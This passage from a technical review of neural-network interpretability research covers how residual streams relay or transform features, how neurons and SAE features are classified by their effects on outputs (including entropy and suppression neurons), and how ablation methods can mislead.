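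Longon found channels across the whole range, but the distribution depended on the type of block. Three of the seven blocks studied are downsampling blocks, which halve the image's width and height and double the number of channels. Overwriting dominated in all three. The old values don't fit the new format, so even the bypass has to change them with a layer of weights. The other blocks were less skewed, except the last, where every channel had a ratio below 0.25. Longon did not establish why the skew occurs.

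In the three blocks without a strong skew, channels with higher ratios had significantly smaller weights in the block's final layers. This fits the earlier point that a residual layer passes its input on unchanged by adding nothing to it. Looking for small weights in these final layers is also a rough way to find candidate skip channels without making any images.

The evidence for active erasing is weaker. If a block erases old features, it should add negative values when those features are present. On natural photographs, overwritten channels showed this pattern more than skip channels in only one of the three blocks. Much of the apparent overwriting may therefore be new features outweighing old ones rather than erasing them.

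### Relaying as part of a computation

Longon (2025) later used the mix ratio in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* to look for channels that respond to the same pattern at different sizes. A channel qualified if its ratio was between 2/3 and 3/2 and if enlarging the first image made the block respond more strongly to it. Four of the blocks had 6, 2, 23 and 46 qualifying channels, about 1.5% to 18% of each block's total.

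In these channels, the bypass seems to deliver a small version of a pattern, such as a cylinder at a certain angle, and the block adds a larger version. Their sum responds to both sizes, which neither part does alone. The bypass supplies half of this computation by passing one feature on unchanged, so a researcher who labelled it only as a relay would miss its purpose.

Longon then replaced the qualifying channels in two blocks with their average values. After accounting for accuracy on normal photographs, this reduced the network's accuracy on enlarged ones slightly more than replacing other channels did. The difference was consistent across degrees of enlargement.

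Both studies rely on synthetic images, and the results can change from one run to the next. The 2025 test omitted one of the conditions used in 2024, so at least as many channels should have passed. Yet only two passed in a block where at least four had passed the stricter 2024 test. Longon notes that feature visualisation has a random element, which may account for the difference.

Synthetic images are also extreme cases. A mix ratio is based on a channel's responses to two images, each designed to activate one component as strongly as possible, whereas an ordinary photograph may contain moderate amounts of both features. In the 2024 study, Longon repeated the size test with the nine natural photographs that most activated each component, and 23 channels passed both versions. This supports the finding for those channels, but the test still used only the strongest activations.

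### Tracing features through a language model

In language models, researchers trace sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of single entries of the residual stream. They usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so the features are not numbered consistently across layers and researchers have to work out which ones correspond.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched features in GPT-2 Small by comparing their activations on 10 million tokens. They called a feature "passed through" if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a feature in the next layer. A feature for panic, for instance, persisted through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers.

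At each layer, however, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared by this standard, and in the later layers 80% did. This turnover is high for a stream in which information stays until something removes it. The strict threshold may explain part of it, since a pair of features with a correlation of 0.94 counts as one disappearance and one appearance. Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the lost features survived in the part of the next stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They found no sign of this and suggested that the features might have split or merged.

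Some new features looked like combinations of old ones. A layer 2 feature that responded to mentions of Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 features were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This resembles a logical AND, which would make the later feature the result of a transformation. But this correlation doesn't show that the two earlier features caused the later one to activate.

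### Carried over, modified or new

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, sorted features by origin using only the autoencoders' weights. Each SAE feature has a decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. For a feature in the stream after a layer, they found the most similar decoder vector in the stream before the layer, in the MLP's output and in the attention output. The cosine similarities determine the label:

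| Best match in the old stream | Best match in the MLP or attention output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated (carried over) |
| High | High | Processed (modified) |
| Low | High | Newborn (new) |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

They applied this mainly to Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model from Google. One feature in layer 17, for gauge bosons (a type of particle), had a similarity of 0.79 to an MLP feature for theoretical physics and 0.48 to an old feature for particle physics experiments. They labelled it "processed" because the MLP seemed to have added a theoretical aspect to an existing topic. They gave the same label to a feature in layer 7 with a similarity of 0.82 to the MLP and only 0.3 to the old stream.

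These labels depend heavily on what counts as "high". The threshold varies by layer. In a different experiment, Laptev and colleagues built chains of features and cut them wherever the match with the old stream fell below 0.5. With that threshold, both features would be labelled new. But even a match of 0.3 is well above chance. If the directions were random, the best of about 16,000 matches in this model's stream would reach only about 0.08.

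To check the labels, Laptev and colleagues recorded which of a feature's matches were active on the same token. The largest group, which they called "From nowhere", had no active match. Among the other features, the share from the MLP alone fell after layer 18, while the share from the old stream alone rose. So the late layers of Gemma seemed to carry more features over, whereas Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover in the late layers of GPT-2 Small. The models, autoencoders and matching rules all differ, so it is unclear which causes the disagreement.

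The same feature also fell into different groups on different tokens. For example, a topic might already be in the residual stream at one word and come from the MLP at another. Whether a layer relays or creates a feature therefore depends partly on the text, so a single label per feature can only describe what usually happens.

### Transitions that similar directions miss

Laptev and colleagues found that removing a feature's best match from the model often switched the feature off, and that this worked better than removing a random one of the five closest matches. Similar directions are therefore a reasonable sign of a causal link, though they are a much poorer guide to which features have no link.

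Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in which an old feature and an MLP feature together predict a feature in the next stream. In one layer of Pythia-160M, they tested 262,735 such combinations by removing the MLP feature's contribution. In 38,125 of them, the later feature changed by at least two standard deviations, which they counted as a strong effect.

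In 88.0% of the strong cases, neither the old feature nor the MLP feature had a similarity of 0.7 or more to the later one. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1% of the strong cases. But when the MLP feature's similarity was at least 0.7, the effect was strong 70.2% of the time. In a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, 53.6% of the strong cases fell below 0.7.

These percentages count combinations, and one later feature can belong to many of them, so they do not mean that 88.0% of features are mislabelled. A feature could have a close match in the old stream and also depend on several MLP features that point in other directions. It would count as carried over, even though the layer had changed when or how strongly it was active.

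Another approach is to remove what a layer carries over before looking for features. *ReSAE* (2026) fits a linear function that predicts a later stream from an earlier one, subtracts the prediction and trains the autoencoder on the remainder:

$$r_{later} = h_{later} - (A\,h_{earlier} + c)$$

Here h is the stream at each layer, and A and c are the fitted weights and constant. This matches the standard used earlier for transforming neurons. But as with R², the linear function can account for most of a nonlinear neuron's output if that output is nearly linear on the sample.

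Researchers can also train the autoencoders so that their features correspond from the start. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained each layer's features to predict the next layer's features. Across eight language models, the connections between neighbouring layers were more concentrated on a few features than with seven other methods. Because the training directly rewards this concentration, Kaneko and colleagues do not treat it as evidence that the features are interpretable, and it is also weak evidence of relaying. Training the autoencoders to correspond may overstate the continuity between layers, whereas autoencoders trained separately may split a feature that the model carries over intact.

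## Classifying neurons by their effect on the output

Researchers can also classify a neuron by which next tokens it makes more or less likely, rather than by what activates it. This suits neurons near the end of a language model, where few layers remain to change their output. Gurnee and colleagues compare such neurons to motor neurons, because it is more natural to describe them by what they do than by what they detect.

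### Projecting the output weights onto the vocabulary

The unembedding matrix, which scores the possible next tokens, has one row $u_t$ for each token t. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of that row with the final residual stream, so each unit of a neuron's activation changes the logit by approximately

$$\ell_t = u_t \cdot w_{out}$$

Researchers call this way of translating an internal vector into tokens the logit lens. It requires only the model's weights and no input text. If a neuron adds 2 to one token's logit and nothing to the others, that token becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the rest.

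GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the projection gives 50,257 numbers per neuron. Gurnee and colleagues summarise them with the variance and two other statistics:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t^4, \qquad z_t = \frac{\ell_t - \bar{\ell}}{s}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average effect and s the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows on which side they lie. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

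Take a vocabulary of 20 tokens, of which two are years and ten begin with a space:

| Role | Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +2 for the two years, 0 for the rest | 0.36 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Suppression | −2 for the two years, 0 for the rest | 0.36 | −2.7 | 8.1 |
| Partition | +1 for tokens with a space, −1 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the years lie three standard deviations above the average and the other tokens lie a third of a standard deviation below it. The kurtosis is therefore 0.1 × 3⁴ + 0.9 × (1/3)⁴, or about 8.1. It can be much higher in a real vocabulary. A neuron that raised 350 of GPT-2's tokens equally and did not change the others would have a kurtosis of about 142.

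Gurnee and colleagues found clear examples of all three roles in GPT-2 Medium. One neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Another lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A third raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest, so it mainly affects whether the next token starts a new word.

The three statistics don't classify every neuron. A neuron that adds 2 to "he", subtracts 2 from "she" and leaves the other 18 tokens unchanged has a kurtosis of 10 but no skew, so it is neither a prediction nor a suppression neuron. The labels also assume that the activation is positive. This assumption is safe for GPT-2, because GELU never falls below about −0.17. But a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, which would turn a prediction neuron into a suppression neuron.

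### Promoting first and suppressing last

Prediction neurons become common about halfway through GPT-2 Medium and keep increasing until the last few layers, where suppression neurons suddenly become much more common. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same pattern in five copies of the model trained from different random starting weights. The pattern might have been an artefact of GPT-2 using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end. They therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results.

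Researchers found that suppression neurons are most active when the tokens they suppress are likely. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely fires far more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970". Someone who read only the examples that activate it most strongly would probably conclude that it predicts years, which is the opposite of its effect.

Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. The same model has several neurons that promote years and several that suppress them. Their errors may be somewhat independent, so together they could give a better estimate than any one of them. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it by removing the neurons in combination.

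### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some influential neurons have almost no effect on the logits according to the projection. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. It had the 15th-largest weights of any neuron in the model, despite a training penalty on large weights, but its projected effects varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron.

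The projection leaves out the final normalisation. Before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}$$

A neuron that makes the stream larger increases the divisor, and that shrinks everything else in the stream. Suppose the stream has four entries and the vocabulary has two tokens. A's logit is the first entry after normalisation and B's is the second, and the unembedding ignores the other two. A neuron then adds (0, 0, 4, −4):

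| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (2, −2, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 4, −4) |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Logits of A and B | 1.41 and −1.41 | 0.63 and −0.63 |
| Probability of A | 94% | 78% |
| Loss if A is correct | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Loss if B is correct | 2.89 | 1.51 |

The loss is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The unembedding maps the neuron's output to zero, and A is still the more likely token, but its probability has fallen. The entropy of the prediction rises from 0.31 to 0.76 bits, which is why Gurnee and colleagues call these entropy neurons.

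They also found a neuron with nearly opposite output weights (a cosine of −0.89) that made the model more confident. In the example, a neuron that adds (0, 0, −4, 4) would restore the original 94% if the last two entries were already 4 and −4. If they were zero, it would lower A's probability to 78%, just as the first neuron does. A neuron's effect therefore depends on what is already in the stream, which might explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw the entropy neuron make predictions more confident instead of less.

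Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, they found about a dozen directions that the unembedding almost ignores, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, in absolute terms. They called this the total effect. For the direct effect, they did the same but kept the LayerNorm divisor at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through the divisor is

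$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

In the four-entry example, the direct effect is zero and the share is 1. Stolfo and colleagues compared the two effects in GPT-2 Small across 25,600 tokens of web text. They found no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but a large one for six entropy neurons. The share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect takes some other route.

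Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, may be one cause of the difference. Two versions of Pythia-160M differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. In the version trained with it, some directions came closer to having no effect on the unembedding's output. Stolfo and colleagues did not test whether that version also had more entropy neurons.

Entropy neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. In the example, the neuron raises the loss by 0.19 when A is correct and lowers it by 1.37 when B is correct. On real text, one of the six neurons in GPT-2 Small likewise raised the loss slightly on correct predictions and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

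Repeated text can easily lead to such mistakes, because a model that has detected a repetition predicts with very high confidence that it will continue. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. When they stopped the same neuron from rising above its average level in the original passage during the copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On natural repetitions in web text, it fell by up to 20%.

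### Neurons that switch attention heads off

Other neurons affect the prediction by controlling attention. Each attention layer contains several heads. At every token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1, and outputs a mixture of their information weighted by those shares. Heads often put nearly all of their attention on the marker that opens the text. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the vector from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens and is the same for every text, so a head that attends only to the marker is effectively switched off.

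Suppose a head gives the marker 20% of its attention and the other tokens 80%. Attention shares depend exponentially on scores, so raising the marker's score by 4.3 increases its share to 95%. The other tokens' total contribution falls by a factor of 16, but their relative proportions stay the same.

A neuron can raise the score by changing the head's query, the vector that the head compares with each token's key to decide where to attend. If $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces the query and $k_{BOS}$ is the marker's key, the neuron's effect on the score is proportional to

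$$h = (W_Q \, w_{out}) \cdot k_{BOS}$$

The neuron tends to switch the head off if h is positive and on if h is negative. Gurnee and colleagues calculated h for every pair of neuron and head in GPT-2 Medium, using output weights scaled to the same length. They then removed the contribution of the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 from the input of a single head in layer 5. Where the neuron had been active, removing it made the head pay less attention to the marker and increased the head's output, as expected from the score.

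The vocabulary projection cannot detect this role because the tokens affected depend on what the head would otherwise have written. The experiment measured effects only up to the head's output, so it shows that the neuron controls the head but not how this affects the model's predictions.

### Input features and output features

A projection shows which tokens a vector favours, but not whether activating that vector makes the model produce them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this directly for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of the residual stream rather than for neurons. Their results therefore describe directions that may involve many neurons, or information that did not come from any neuron in that layer.

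For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that its decoder vector favours most. The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. They took up to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active, found the most activating token in each, and calculated

$$S_{in} = \frac{\text{most activating tokens that are on the list}}{\text{all most activating tokens}}$$

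For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and greatly increased the feature's activation. They then looked at whichever token on the list the model ranked highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is the change in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, for instance, the top-ranked token might have risen from rank 300 with a probability of 0.0001 to rank 1 with a probability of 0.6. The score would be 0.999 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.0001, or about 0.6. This is close to the token's new probability because a token with a high probability also has a high rank, so the rank hardly affects the score.

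Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200. In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. For example, a feature in layer 8 of the smaller model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and increasing it made the model write about hair.

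A few features scored high on both input and output. One in layer 18 responded to "contact", and increasing it made the model write "lenses", which was further down the feature's list. It apparently recognised one word and promoted another that often follows it, so labelling it only "input" or "output" would leave out part of what it does.

The output score has a practical use in steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its text towards a concept. Earlier work had found SAE features poor at this. Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1 and tested them on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Another language model rated the text for its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it followed the instructions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The results for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were:

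| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is fair relative to AxBench's published figures. Relative to their own repetition of that baseline, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. They suggest that the two baselines differ because of different instructions or an unstable rating model. Selection also discards concepts whose features score badly, so the last two rows may not cover the same concepts.

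In a separate test, they counted how often steered text contained tokens from the feature's list. Among features from later layers, selecting those with the highest output scores raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4 per text. The score therefore provides information beyond layer depth, although the test and the score use the same token list.

### What low scores in the middle layers mean

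Middle-layer features scored low on both measures. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles, neither closely tied to the input nor directly promoting words. Such a feature might represent the topic of a passage, or provide information that a later layer uses to compute an answer.

But a failure of the logit lens would produce the same result, because both scores depend on its list of 20 tokens. If the list is wrong, it will contain neither the tokens that activate the feature nor the tokens the feature promotes. The input score is also not a substitute for precision and recall. A feature could respond perfectly to French text and still have an input score of zero, since the words that activate it most would vary between passages.

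The logit lens is known to be weak in early layers. Arad and colleagues respond by pointing to features in layers 0 and 1 that have sensible token lists and high input scores. This doesn't show that the lens works in the middle layers. Gemma 2, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a feature that represents the current word can be readable at the start even if the lens fails later, once the model has changed the residual stream.

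The neutral prompt is another possible cause. A feature that helps the model recall a capital city may have no effect after "In my experience,", which mentions no country.

Two further measurements would help separate these explanations. The first is each middle-layer feature's precision and recall for a property such as language or topic, measured without the list. The second is how much increasing the feature changes the whole next-token distribution on text where the feature is normally active. Reliable recognition or a large effect on tokens outside the list would show that the lens had missed something. If a feature mainly changed later features and had little direct effect on any token, that would be better evidence of an intermediate role. Until someone makes these measurements, the role of a feature that scores low on both tests is unknown.

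### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

Recent work defines a neuron's role by the tokens whose prediction depends most on it. Stolfo and colleagues had already found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise gives common tokens probabilities higher than their frequencies.

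Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for neurons that matter especially for rare tokens. In the last layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss. Their rare tokens came from the least frequent 15%, after excluding an even rarer group that gave erratic results. When they ranked the neurons by effect, about 1% formed a plateau at the top, with more influence than the trend among the other neurons would predict. They called these rare-token neurons. The same analysis on common tokens showed no plateau.

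An absolute change does not show whether a neuron helps or harms the prediction. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), an earlier study of the same phenomenon, separates neurons that boost rare tokens from those that suppress them. It also describes how a small, influential group of neurons emerges during training.

A neuron can also have a large effect on rare tokens without specifically promoting or suppressing them. In the LayerNorm example, the entropy neuron wrote nothing specific to either token, but it changed the loss by 0.19 when the likely token was correct and by 1.37, seven times as much, when the unlikely token was correct. Models usually give rare tokens low probabilities, so an entropy neuron could easily rank near the top of a list of neurons that affect rare tokens. Measuring how much of each plateau neuron's effect passes through the LayerNorm divisor would show how much the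 plateau and entropy neurons overlap.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the rare-token neurons form a separate module. These neurons' activations were more coordinated than those of random neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, describing 95% of the variation in their activations took 72% as many independent patterns as there were neurons, compared with 89% for a random group. Removing a single attention head chosen for its influence affected the rare-token neurons about as much as removing one that wasn't, so no head seemed to be a dedicated route. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) reports the same conclusions for GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

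The evidence against clustering is weaker than that title suggests. Liu and colleagues tested for groups of neurons whose activations share information. In all five models they tabulated, the rare-token neurons had higher clustering scores than random ones (0.38 versus 0.15 in Pythia-1.4B, for example). The difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B, but its consistency across models leaves open whether these neurons form clusters.

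## Checking a role by intervention

Activations and weights show what a neuron responds to and what it could contribute, but not whether the network needs it. To find out, a researcher changes the neuron's activation, lets the rest of the network run as usual and compares the results:

$$\text{effect} = m(a) - m(a^*)$$

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, a* is the replacement, and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. The researcher chooses both a* and m, and either choice can change the conclusion.

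The change should also be the specific one the label predicts, as in Harding's test with "is" and "are". A rise in average loss shows only that the neuron has some effect.

### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 after a singular noun and 6 after a plural one, and the two are equally common. Later layers compute the score for a plural verb as a − 5. After a plural noun the score is therefore 1, and the common interventions change it as follows:

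| Method | Replacement | New score | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5 | 6 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled ablation | 4 or 6, at random | −1 or 1 | 2 or 0 |
| Activation patching | 4, copied from a run with a singular noun | −1 | 2 |

Zero ablation exaggerates the neuron's importance here. The neuron's information about number accounts for at most 2 points, but zeroing the neuron also removes a constant amount that the later layers rely on. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that zeroing is simple but may produce activations unlike any in normal use.

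Mean ablation keeps the neuron's average activation but removes the information carried by its variation. However, this neuron's mean is 5, an activation it never has, and a nonlinear later layer might respond to it in unusual ways. Setting units to their means can also do more damage than setting them to zero, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found in image networks (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018), perhaps because many ReLU units are often at zero anyway.

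Resampled ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another input, so each replacement is a value that really occurs. But this can add false information as well as remove true information, and several neurons resampled from different inputs may form a combination that never occurs. Activation patching copies the activation from one chosen input, so it detects only the effects of what differs between the two inputs. If a verb comes next in both inputs, a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" would have the same activation in each, and patching it would have no effect even if the model could not do the task without it.

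All four methods need a separate run for each neuron. Gradient attribution avoids this by estimating the effect as (a − a*) times the slope of m at a. One backward pass gives the slopes for every neuron. In the example above, the estimate is exact because the score is a linear function of a. But if the score rises with a up to 1 and then stays at 1, the slope at an activation of 4 is zero. The estimated effect is then also zero, although zeroing the neuron would lower the score by 1.

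Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the slope over several steps between a* and a. The slope is 1 for the first quarter of the way from 0 to 4, so the exact average gives the correct answer, 4 × 0.25 = 1. With only ten steps, two fall in that quarter and the estimate is 0.8. The method is slower than taking a single gradient and still approximate.

### When another neuron can do the same job

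Two neurons, A and B, both have an activation of 1 when a feature is present. The table shows the output for two ways in which a later layer might combine them:

| | Either is enough: min(A + B, 1) | Both are necessary: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 |
| A set to zero | 1 | 0 |
| B set to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 |

The effects of removing neurons one at a time can't simply be added together. In the first network, removing either neuron alone has no effect, although the output depends entirely on the pair. In the second, each neuron seems to be responsible for the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice the actual output.

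A backup neuron is harder to notice because it may be off in normal use. Suppose a feature has strength x = 1, A equals x, B equals ReLU(x − A), and the output is A + B. B is normally zero, but when the researcher removes A, B rises to 1 and the output stays the same. Holding B at its usual value while removing A would show what A contributes. Stolfo and colleagues similarly held the LayerNorm divisor fixed to separate one route from another.

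Morcos and colleagues reasoned that training with dropout could lead a network to store the same information in several units, but only in as many as the dropout rate required. They trained small networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10% to 30%. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on the true labels.

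One remedy is to remove neurons in groups, but there are too many groups to test them all. A layer of 3,072 neurons has 4.7 million pairs alone. Researchers usually rank the neurons by some property and remove more and more of them in that order, so the result depends on the ranking. Hintze and Adami had the same difficulty with redundant relays in the digit network.

### Whether class-selective neurons matter

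A class-selective neuron responds much more to one category of image than to the others. Such neurons look like obvious recognisers, and researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether networks need them.

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

The first average is the unit's activation on its favourite class, and the second is its activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. In image networks, a unit means a whole channel. They zeroed units one at a time and compared each rise in test loss with the unit's index. The correlation was only 0.095 in a small network trained on MNIST. It was −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer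 residual network trained on the larger ImageNet, removing selective channels again did no more damage than removing the others.

They concluded that selective units may not be necessary and that studying them may be misleading. But redundancy could produce the same results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes follow-up studies that disagreed. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units, but when they removed many units together, selectivity seemed to help. Zhou and colleagues found that removing class-selective units could lower accuracy on particular classes while raising it on others. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so using it as m hid the effect.

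Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selectivity in the first place. It only removes a unit from a network whose training took that unit for granted. They therefore added selectivity to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, cutting average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Cutting it to 0.12 left accuracy close to the original 51.6%. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% in accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Strongly encouraging selectivity reduced the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy to about 25%.

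The network's selectivity might have been spread over combinations of units, where measuring single units would miss it. To check, the researchers searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum fell too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes more broadly that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead anyone trying to understand how a network works.

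A network can work without selective neurons, so they are optional, but another network trained in the ordinary way may still have learned them and depend on them. Selectivity for a class is also a narrow kind of recognition. A curve detector may respond to wheels, cups and cats, which would give it a low class-selectivity index even if it recognises curves very well. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

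Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed 50-layer residual networks as they trained on ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network, but stayed high in the last part. In two of the three early and middle parts, removing the most selective channels did clearly more damage early in training than later, but even then, removing random channels did more. In the last part, removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

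This last result differs from that of Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers. This may be because Morcos and colleagues removed channels one at a time, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed progressively larger groups. The two training experiments also gave different results. Penalising selectivity from the start reduced accuracy in the 50-layer network, whereas it had helped or done little harm in the smaller ones. Starting the penalty at the fifth epoch made little difference.

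The evidence now supports the claim that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance in the early and middle layers of a trained image network, but is more informative near the output and early in training. This claim is narrower than the one from 2018.

### A neuron that indicates but does not control

Neuron 2123 in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the "exception handler" described earlier, is a good example of the gap between signalling something and causing it. Balogh also picked out seven "consensus" neurons that are on for most tokens, and counted how many of them were on at each one. The norm in the table is the length of the vector that the layer adds to the stream:

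| Consensus neurons on | Tokens with neuron 2123 on | Average output norm | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 4 of 7 | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The count is therefore a good indicator of how much the layer matters at a given token. Chance selection doesn't explain the pattern. Balogh drew 1,000 random groups, each with seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one, and none showed as wide a range in the second column.

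Zeroing neuron 2123 hardly changed perplexity at any level of consensus, even though the figures above might suggest that the neuron switches the layer from one mode to the other. Forcing it on when all seven consensus neurons were active had no measurable effect either. Balogh compares the neuron to a display of the vote count in an election, which can be removed without changing the result.

Redundancy is an alternative explanation, and a serious one, because neuron 2123 has close companions. The follow-up, *Darkness Visible*, describes a "Core" of five neurons, including 2123, that fire together almost without exception. It also names ten "Differentiators", which mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five "Specialists", which detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks. Zeroing whole groups gave these results:

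| Group | Share of output norm when 2123 is strongly active | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Core (5 neurons) | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators (10) | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists (5) | 4% | −0.3% |
| All 20 together | — | +2.1% |

Removing the whole Core still did almost nothing, so the other four Core neurons weren't compensating for the loss of 2123. The Core pushes the prediction towards very common words such as "the" and "and". Balogh suggests that the rest of the stream already supplies or overrides this push, so a large output can have a small effect. The groups do interact somewhat, though, because the three separate changes add up to 1.2%, well short of 2.1%.

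The effect also varied between tokens, which the average of 0.2% does not show. Without the Core, perplexity rose by 2.4% on tokens where few consensus neurons were on and fell by 0.4% on tokens where most were.

The choice of measure affects another of Balogh's conclusions. *Darkness Visible* calls the layer counterproductive when all seven consensus neurons are on, because it lowers the average probability of the correct token by 0.02. In the earlier study, however, removing the layer at those tokens raised perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true because very low probabilities raise perplexity sharply. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 without the layer, and 0.8 and 0.05 with it. The layer lowers the average probability from 0.455 to 0.425, but lowers perplexity from 10.5 to 5. Balogh proposes skipping the layer at such tokens to save computation,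 but the perplexity result suggests that this would make the model's predictions worse.

Other discrepancies are harder to explain. The first paper reports that neuron 2123's activation exceeds 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and 1.0 on 6.2%. The second reports 70.9% and 11.3% for the same thresholds, on a similar amount of text from the same Wikipedia collection. The second paper also counts activations below −0.1, but this can't explain the difference at 1.0.

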